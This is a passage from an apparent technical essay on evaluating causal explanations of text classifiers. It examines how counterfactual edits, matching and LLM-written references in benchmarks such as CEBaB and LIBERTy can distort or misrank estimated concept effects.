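Suppose complaining about the service lowers a predicted rating by 1.0 stars and complaining about the ambiance lowers it by 1.1. If an editor adds 20 words to every complaint about service, and the model takes off 0.01 stars per word, the estimated drops are 1.2 and 1.1, in the wrong order. Adding 20 words to both kinds of complaint would give 1.2 and 1.3, which are both too large but in the right order. Equal errors are therefore enough for order-faithfulness.

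Averaging over several edits doesn't remove errors that an editor makes every time, and the *LIBERTy* results suggest that they matter. On the medical posts, edits put only 50 of 105 pairs of symptoms in the right order, compared with 93 for the fine-tuned embedding. These rankings use averages over many posts, so random errors should mostly have cancelled.

Matching can violate the assumption too. In the earlier example, a hidden concept made A's effect look like 0.3 when it was really 0.1. Every real input with the new value of A also has a different value of the hidden concept, so matching would give 0.3 as well. The theorem still holds, because these matches don't count as approximate counterfactuals under its definition.

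Even when the assumption holds, a single dataset can rank two effects in the wrong order. If the true effects are 0.30 and 0.28, and their estimates are independent with a standard error of 0.02 each, the ranking will be wrong about one time in four.

### Can we trust the reference effects?

Comparing an estimate with reference effects is unreliable if the references are wrong. In *CEBaB*, one edited review serves as an example of bad ambiance and reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Another version, meant to leave the ambiance unmentioned, reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Raters gave the first version one star and the second five, although removing a complaint about the ambiance raised scores by only 0.91 stars on average. The editor changed the diner's whole opinion, so an explanation that correctly predicted the effect of ambiance alone would have a large error on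 this pair.

The dataset's checks didn't catch the problem. Three of the five annotators agreed that the second version didn't mention the ambiance, so the edit met its goal. Annotators labelled only the food, service, ambiance and noise, so an edit can change anything else about a review and still pass.

References written by a language model can have similar faults. Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reference edits for their tweets about political and social topics. One tweet in the voice of a teenage girl began "OMG, like". When GPT-4 changed the writer to a farmer, the new version began "Gosh", which may also make her sound older. ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.39 on these data, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. However, Gat and colleagues caution that a language model also wrote the references. Two related models may make the same unintended changes.

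Toker and colleagues avoid edits by regenerating each text from equations, but they chose the equations themselves. They argue that this doesn't matter, because an explanation should describe the model's behaviour whether or not the model learned something true about the world. This is a good defence of using invented data, but it is less convincing for total effects, which depend on the equations as well as the model. As in the invented job market, a method can score lower because it doesn't account for how the simulated world works, even if it describes the model's response to each concept perfectly.

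The reference effects in *LIBERTy* are exact only for texts that GPT-4o writes from a particular prompt. In a published example, the researchers changed a nurse's gender and department. The original interview calls the nurse "James", but the new one gives no name and opens with different small talk. A model's reaction to these details counts as part of the reference effect, although no explanation method could be expected to predict it.

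Annotators rated how plausible each pair was as two versions of the same person's text. The average was 4.4 out of 5, though only 4.1 for the job statements. These ratings support the general quality of the texts, but they don't measure how much the incidental changes affect a model's output. To measure this effect, researchers could list the same concept values in a different order in the prompt, generate each text again and run the explained model on both versions. Any difference in output would come from the wording, and the average size of the difference would be the error to expect from even a perfect explanation.
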